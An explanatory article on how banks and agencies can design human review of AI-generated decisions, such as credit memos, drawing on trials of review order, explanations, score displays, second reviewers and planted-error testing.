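*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies. Some banned decisions without human involvement, some emphasised that staff could depart from the algorithm's output, and some required meaningful human input. Green argues that the evidence does not show that people can perform the oversight these policies require. He also argues that if people can't catch the errors, requiring oversight can do harm by giving false reassurance, making it easier to adopt faulty systems, and letting agencies and vendors avoid responsibility because an employee signed the decision.

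An example illustrates the second objection. Suppose a bank will adopt a system only if at most 3 per cent of decisions are wrong. A vendor's product gets 6 per cent wrong, but the vendor argues that reviewers will catch half of these errors. The bank buys it, but reviewers catch only 20 per cent of the errors and wrongly change 1 per cent of the correct outputs. In 10,000 cases, they correct 120 of the 600 errors and add 94 of their own, which leaves 574. The bank would have rejected the system if it had known that the error rate after review would be 5.7 per cent.

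People sometimes do catch errors, as defenders of oversight rules can point out. The Allegheny County hotline staff did, and so did the spare-parts merchants who adjusted demand forecasts. But both groups had information of their own, and reviewers without any may do much worse. The evidence supports oversight in particular settings, but not the general assumption that a person makes a system safe.

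Another reply is that the rules seldom rely on a reviewer alone. The AI Act also sets requirements for data quality, accuracy, risk management and record-keeping, and effective challenge tests the model itself. A bank that complied with all of them could not use a signature to excuse a bad score. This reply is stronger for credit scoring, where both sets of rules apply, than for a language model's memo at a US bank, where SR 26-2 does not apply and the OCC's framework is optional. It also depends on enforcement, because human sign-off is easier to arrange and show than accurate data.

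Review has purposes besides reducing errors. A refused applicant may want to explain herself to someone who can reconsider, and a bank needs someone who is answerable for its loans. Green's objection leaves these reasons intact but affects who should be answerable. An analyst who gets nine minutes for a 25-minute check has little control over the result. If she alone takes the blame for a missed error, the managers who set her workload have no reason to change it.

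Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm and present evidence that its planned oversight works. The public would then have a say before the agency adopted it. A private bank has no equivalent public process, but its board or supervisor could ask for the same evidence and refuse to count human review as a safeguard until the bank had measured how many errors its reviewers catch and how many they introduce.

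Small lenders would find that hard. If 5 per cent of a system's outputs are wrong, a lender needs about 800 files to observe 40 errors. If reviewers caught 16 of those 40, their true catch rate could plausibly be from about 25 to 55 per cent. A lender with 200 applications a year would need four years to collect that many files, and its system would probably have changed by then.

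## Trials of ways to design the review

A bank can change what its reviewers see and in what order, how long they have, and what they must write down. A useful change helps them tell wrong advice from right. Some of the changes researchers have tested mainly lead people to follow less of the advice, whether it is right or wrong, which can improve decisions when the system is poor but worsen them when it is good. Most of the trials took place outside finance, with online participants or medical staff.

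### Judging before seeing the advice

An analyst who grades a loan before seeing the model's grade can't anchor on it. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this order with 19 veterinary radiologists. Each looked at X-rays of 40 dogs and decided which of 33 findings were present. One group saw the AI's answers from the start, while the other gave provisional answers, then saw the AI's and could revise their own. The radiologists who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised their answers. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so some of this disagreement was under-reliance. But the group that saw the AI's answers from the start gained little from following them more often, because it also followed the wrong ones.

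Answering first took no extra time, but it made radiologists who disagreed with the AI less likely to want a colleague's opinion. A bank that asks its analysts to answer first therefore can't count on them to escalate doubtful files themselves.

People may also defend an answer once they have recorded it. In an experiment reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each additional point of confidence in the first answer, on a five-point scale, was associated with 42 per cent lower odds of switching to the AI's answer. This held after the researchers accounted for whether the person or the AI was right, but the analysis covered only 27 people.

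In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) tested the design on predictions about loans and about defendants awaiting trial, but their participants were online workers. According to Fogliato and colleagues, asking for a prediction first improved accuracy only marginally.

The order in which people read written output also matters. In *First Impressions* (2026), an AI summary of a product swayed people's ratings more when they read it before customers' reviews than after, while the reviews had the same influence in either position. This supports giving an analyst the accounts before the memo. However, starting with the AI seemed to help in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026), where recruiters at Denmark's largest job portal produced the most gender-balanced lists of candidates when they looked at the AI's suggestions and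 then searched for more people themselves. The recruiters chose when to use the suggestions, so the jobs may have differed in other ways. The finding also may not apply to credit grades, which tend to narrow a search, while a list of candidates can widen it.

A firm could go further and never show the reviewer the system's advice. It would collect the two judgments separately and combine them by formula. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) favours this approach over ordinary advice. It suits grades and forecasts better than memos, which are hard to combine by formula.

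### Prompts that force thought

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, brought cognitive forcing functions from medicine into research on AI advice. These are steps, such as a checklist or a compulsory pause, that interrupt a quick decision so that the person has to think. The researchers tested three versions, in which participants had to click a button to see the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own decision first.

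The 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75 per cent of the meals. The table shows how people did at picking the ingredient.

| | No AI | Advice and explanation at once | Advice with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
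| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of right answers by 19 points. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so this gain alone should have raised the overall score by almost 5 points, but the score rose by only 1. The forced participants must therefore have done about 5 points worse when the AI was right, because they rejected more good advice.

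People found the forcing versions more complex to use. Those who enjoy demanding mental work tended to benefit more, so at a bank, the analysts who put in the least thought might improve the least.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study of 373 people in which three forcing steps failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, participants found shortest paths through a network or corrected spelling and grammar. Some received only part of an explanation so that they would work out the rest. They followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who got no explanation, but people who got the full explanation did better still. None of these forcing trials used credit files or demand forecasts.

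Warnings slow reviewers less than compulsory pauses do. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments set in medicine in which warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias. However, the European bankers and personnel staff also received a warning, and the biased grades still swayed them.

### Explanations

An explanation can help people spot a mistake they would miss if they saw only the recommendation. This is most likely when checking the explanation takes less effort than doing the whole task, a pattern found in five experiments with 731 people that *AI Watchdog* summarises. For example, an analyst can check a figure in a memo within seconds if there is a page number beside it, but she would have to redo the analysis to judge a paragraph about why the borrower is a moderate risk.

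In the most encouraging trial, loan officers who saw the factors behind a recommendation could spot contradictions and overrode it more accurately. *The Power of Disagreement* adds that officers disagreed more when they and the algorithm judged loans differently, but this kind of disagreement didn't improve decisions.

An explanation did harm in a trial for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 UK adults to imagine they were applying for loans and to accept or challenge five decisions made by an algorithm, three of them wrong. One group saw all the data the algorithm could have used. Another saw the factors it did use, how important each was and the exact rule behind the decision.

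| Decision | Judged correctly with the list of data | Change with factors and rule |
|---|---|---|
| Correct approval | 96% | None |
| Correct refusal | 94% | None |
| Refusal based on wrong data | 92% | None |
| Refusal that relied too much on one fact | 77% | −18 points |
| Refusal that ignored relevant facts | 51% | −20 points |

People who saw the rule felt more confident about challenging decisions but were worse at judging those decisions. Belton and colleagues suggest that people shown a rule check whether the algorithm followed it, even though the rule itself may be wrong. In one case, the algorithm refused an applicant with an income of £280,000 because it never considered income, and the version with the rule also left income out. The participants were consumers judging invented cases, but a bank analyst could make the same mistake when reading a memo that explains its grade but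 omits the lease.

Other explanations had no clear effect. In a test on parole decisions with 48 participants, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports that people agreed with the AI 58.9 per cent of the time without explanations and 56.6 per cent with them, a difference that could be due to chance. A company blog, Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, describes an experiment closer to memo review. Evaluators of project proposals made choices closer to those of four experts when an AI advised them to pass or reject each proposal without explaining why. Adding a language model's written explanation removed this gain, partly because evaluators then rejected more proposals that the experts wanted to keep.

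### A score, a verdict or a flag

A system can display its confidence level to prompt reviewers to look harder at doubtful cases. One of the designs Buçinca and colleagues tested showed the AI's confidence whenever it was low, but people did no better with this design than with an ordinary explanation.

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, tried giving reviewers less information. They asked 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors to judge simplified versions of real loan applications, paying them 10 cents for each correct decision. Some saw the model's exact score, some saw only whether it was above a threshold, and some had no AI. With the threshold at 50 per cent, showing only whether the score was above it made people 4 percentage points more accurate than showing the exact score, and 6 points more accurate than no AI. It also made their decisions about 7 per cent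 faster than showing the exact score. Thresholds of 30 and 70 per cent worked less well.

Suppose the model gives an applicant a 55 per cent chance of repaying. An officer who gives the model too little weight may see 55, notice one late payment and refuse the loan. If she sees only "above 50", she can't distinguish this applicant's score from a 90, so she is more likely to approve, which corrects for her habit of discounting the model's advice.

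The specialists in this trial had no useful information beyond the model's. An officer who has visited the business needs to know whether the model's score is 55 or 90 to judge whether what she learned there outweighs it. The signal alone doesn't show the score, so the design suits routine files better than ones where the reviewer has information the model lacks.

A system can also describe a problem without recommending a decision. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* tested this with 438 clinicians and 516 other people, who chose between medical and police help in mental health emergencies. Recommendations from a biased AI made their choices biased, but flags that only described the situation did not. In a credit memo, the equivalent would be the flag "lease ends in eight months" instead of the recommendation "decline".

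### Choosing which cases people see

Sending only doubtful or expensive cases to people saves time, and works if people do better than the system on those cases. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which an AI was unsure. Showing people the AI's two best answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right and by 5.3 points, which could be chance, when it was wrong. Having people answer smaller parts of the questions without seeing the AI's answers did not produce the same imbalance.

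Data from real loans give some support for human review of ordinary cases. *Second Opinions* studies LendingClub, an American lender that picked some borrowers at random for verification by staff. Among borrowers with identical credit profiles, verification led to higher interest rates. The staff's changes also predicted defaults beyond what the AI had predicted, so the staff seem to have found real risks.

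Random selection also helps a firm find the cases its filter misses. In the credit system described in *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (2026), analysts review every flagged case but only 5 per cent of cleared ones. Suppose the system clears 450 of 500 cases and nine of those clearances are wrong. Analysts would review about 22 cleared cases and find a wrong clearance about once in every two batches of 500, but they would see every false alarm. A manager who judged the system by the errors found would make it flag fewer cases.

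*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates errors in US food-assistance payments and compares reviewing only the cases an AI flags with also reviewing some unflagged ones. When the AI detected every error it could recognise, 21 jurisdictions reached the target error rate by reviewing only flagged cases, and 27 reached it by also reviewing some unflagged ones. When the AI detected fewer errors, the numbers fell to 17 and 25. Reviewing some unflagged cases reduces dependence on the AI, but the simulation assumed how reviewers would behave and did not observe them.

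### Second reviewers and rotation

If two reviewers each catch 60 per cent of errors and their misses are independent, together they catch 84 per cent. They catch fewer if the same errors are hard for both to spot. If each also wrongly changes 2 per cent of correct memos, the pair may wrongly change almost 4 per cent.

The clearest figures come from a test of AI reviewers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. In the seven cases they all missed, Litvak had deleted information from a paper. Adding more reviewers of the same kind may therefore do little to catch an omission like the bakery's missing lease. Litvak did not measure false alarms, which combining the reviewers' findings would increase.

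The case for a second reviewer in banks rests on judgment. The second reviewer should work from the documents without seeing the first reviewer's conclusion, because she may repeat it if she does. A second review roughly doubles the labour on each file, so few banks could afford it for small loans.

The case for rotating reviewers also rests on judgment. Rotation could limit favours to familiar borrowers, and a new reviewer's first estimates have had less time to drift towards the system's. But when an analyst leaves a district, the review loses her local knowledge, which may be her main contribution.

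### Reasons for overrides and limits on small ones

Requiring a reason for each override discourages changes made on a whim and helps a firm learn which kinds of reason lead to better results. It also discourages good overrides, because accepting the advice takes less work than overriding it. A firm can reduce this imbalance by asking for a short reason for acceptance as well.

Planners' records support barring small changes to forecasts, since small adjustments often made the forecasts worse. No trial described in those records imposed a ban, so the records aren't evidence of how planners would respond to one. If the minimum change were 10 per cent, a planner who wants to add 6 per cent might add 10. A small change can also matter when it decides whether a shop stocks a part. Human-Guided Learning avoids a fixed limit by having the model learn how much of each adjustment to keep.

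### Incentives, feedback and time

Bonuses work only if they reward the right thing. Shaw and Nave's participants rejected more wrong answers when given both a bonus and feedback. But at the lender Chen and colleagues studied, evaluating officers on loan quality reduced some losses while others grew.

Feedback may help even without a bonus. Walter (2023), in *Human Oversight Done Right*, describes an online experiment with a biased algorithm. Explaining the algorithm helped more people notice the bias but did not improve their decisions. Feedback on past decisions improved both. Walter expects feedback to work best where the task, the algorithm and the reviewer stay the same. In lending, feedback would also be slow, because it can take months or years to see whether a loan is repaid.

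Time pressure can undo other improvements to the review. In a trial with pathology experts, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reported that the average weight on advice was about 0.5 and that the experts anchored more strongly on the AI when under time pressure. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) measured the effect of extra checking by having one AI model review business briefs written by another. Some briefs contained one wrong figure, such as a number from the wrong period or another company.

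| Figures the AI reviewer could look up | Wrong figures caught |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 32% |
| 3 | 48% |
| 9 | 100% |

Each percentage rests on only 25 faulty briefs, and people may check differently. The test also compared the time spent checking with the time lost to missed errors. Nine look-ups at three minutes each take 27 minutes, and a missed error wastes ten hours, or 600 minutes. Checking everything therefore saves time overall if more than 27/600, or 4.5 per cent, of briefs contain an error.

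### Planted errors as a measure

A bank seldom knows how many real errors its reviewers miss, but it can plant errors in some memos, send the memos through the normal review and count how many of the errors the reviewers correct. The bank also gets this feedback quickly, without waiting to see whether loans are repaid.

The result is an estimate. If reviewers catch 62 of 100 planted errors, the standard error is √(0.62 × 0.38 / 100), or about 0.049. The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from roughly 52 to 72 per cent. If they catch 12 of 20, the catch rate is almost the same, but the interval runs from roughly 39 to 81 per cent. A bank couldn't tell from the smaller test whether its reviewers catch more than half of the errors.

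Even the larger test may be less precise than it looks, because the calculation treats the 100 results as independent. If ten analysts each review ten planted errors, and results from the same analyst have a correlation of 0.2, the interval widens by a factor of √(1 + 9 × 0.2), or 1.67, to about 46 to 78 per cent. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) reports a planted-error result on AI code review that disappeared after a correction of this kind.

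The bank also has to mix in memos it has confirmed are correct. Otherwise, an analyst who objects to everything would get a perfect score. *To Err Is Human* (2025) measures both how many errors an AI finds in research papers and how often the problems it reports are real. The AI caught 60 per cent of 90 planted errors, and people confirmed 263 of the 316 problems it reported in real papers.

Measuring how often reviewers wrongly change correct memos (false overrides) takes a larger sample than measuring how often they catch errors, because correct memos are much more common. Suppose 5 per cent of 1,000 memos are wrong, and reviewers catch 31 of those 50 errors, or 62 per cent. If they wrongly changed 2 of 100 correct memos in the test, the best estimate is that they will wrongly change 19 of the 950 correct ones. But 2 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7 per cent, or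 67 memos. The test can't show whether the review reduces errors, because 67 is more than the 31 errors caught.

Planted errors can also mislead because people tend to choose ones that are easy to write, and the mix may differ from that in real advice. Catch rates vary with the error. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), most AI reviewers caught more errors when the errors were more blatant. Belton and colleagues' participants caught 92 per cent of one type and 51 per cent of another. Suppose analysts catch 90 per cent of wrong figures and 20 per cent of omissions. A test with 80 wrong figures and 20 omissions would give a catch rate of 76 per cent, but if real advice had the reverse mix, the rate would be 34 per cent.

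Planting errors often can make reviewers more alert than usual. If 1 per cent of real memos are wrong and the bank plants errors in another 5 per cent, analysts encounter about six times as many errors as they would without the test. Planting fewer errors is more realistic but makes the test slower. At one planted error per 100 memos, a test with 100 errors takes 10,000 memos. Someone must also remove every planted error before anyone uses the memo to make a decision.

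### A review for an AI-drafted credit memo

The bakery's request for €300,000 shows how a bank could combine these pieces. Here, a step has support from trials if a trial's results favour it, though the trial usually involved different people and a different task.

1. The analyst receives the accounts, bank statements and loan request, but neither the model's grade nor the memo. She answers fixed questions from the documents, such as when each lease ends and which debts fall due within a year. She then records her own grade. *Supported by trials, with mixed results and none on credit memos.*
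2. The software shows her the model's grade and the memo. The memo describes risks without recommending a decision, and every figure links to a page in the source documents. *Supported by trials outside lending.*
3. She checks each figure that affects repayment against the accounts, opens every cited source and compares the memo with her answers. The memo doesn't mention that the bakery's lease ends in eight months, but her answers do. *Judgment only, because the trial of look-ups used an AI reviewer.*
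4. The software escalates the file if the two grades differ by at least two steps, a figure has no source, the memo omits something from the fixed questions or the loan exceeds €250,000. It also escalates a random 5 per cent of other files. The bakery's file qualifies because of the lease and the amount. *Judgment only for these limits. The radiologists' reluctance to seek second opinions supports making escalation automatic.*
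5. A second analyst grades the bakery from the documents before she sees the memo or her colleague's grade. If they still disagree after talking, the credit committee receives both grades and both sets of reasons. *Judgment only.*
6. Whoever changes the model's grade names the fact behind the change and says where it came from. Whoever accepts the grade writes one line as well. *Judgment only.*
7. The bank logs the first answers and grades, the model's version and grade, the original memo, all changes and reasons, the time spent and, later, the repayments. *Judgment only.*
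8. Twice a year, the bank tests the review with 100 planted errors, half of them omissions, and 200 correct memos. Analysts learn which errors they missed and which correct statements they changed. *Supported by trials for the feedback, judgment only for the rest.*

At 25 minutes per memo, each test takes 125 hours, or about 21 working days for one analyst at six productive hours a day. Small lenders could share test memos if their analysts work from similar documents.

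The bank should decide before the first test what counts as failure. Suppose it approved the system on the assumption that reviewers catch 60 per cent of serious errors. If they catch 40 of the 100 planted ones, the 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly 30 to 50 per cent. That is below the assumed rate, so the review is failing even if every form in the log is complete. It is also failing if the analysts' changes do more harm than good at the real error rate, with each mistake weighted by its cost.

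The log can give an earlier warning if it shows that analysts' first grades often differ from the model's but their final grades almost always match, even on memos with planted errors. In that case, analysts are recording their own judgments and then replacing them with the model's.
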